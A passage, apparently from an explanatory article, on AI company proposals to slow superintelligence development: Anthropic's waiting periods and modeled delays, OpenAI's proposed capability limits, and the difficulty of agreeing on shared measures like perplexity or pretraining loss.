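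Amodei also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making later models more capable, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", but by these estimates his proposals would gain much less. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that his group called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

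### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that these limits should loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

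Agreed limits would answer the objection that rivals would overtake a company that slowed down alone, so they could remove far more risk than a six-week delay at one company, with less disadvantage to each. At Checkpoint Charlie the tanks left safely because each side could see the other's tank move before moving its own. But according to Constantin, OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Anthropic has already made a small concession by delaying, while OpenAI's potentially large one has so far required nothing of it.

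The companies would also need to measure the same thing. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record on pretraining loss, a closely related measure, and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that the score does not capture reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay below the limit and still build a more dangerous system by putting more effort into that stage.
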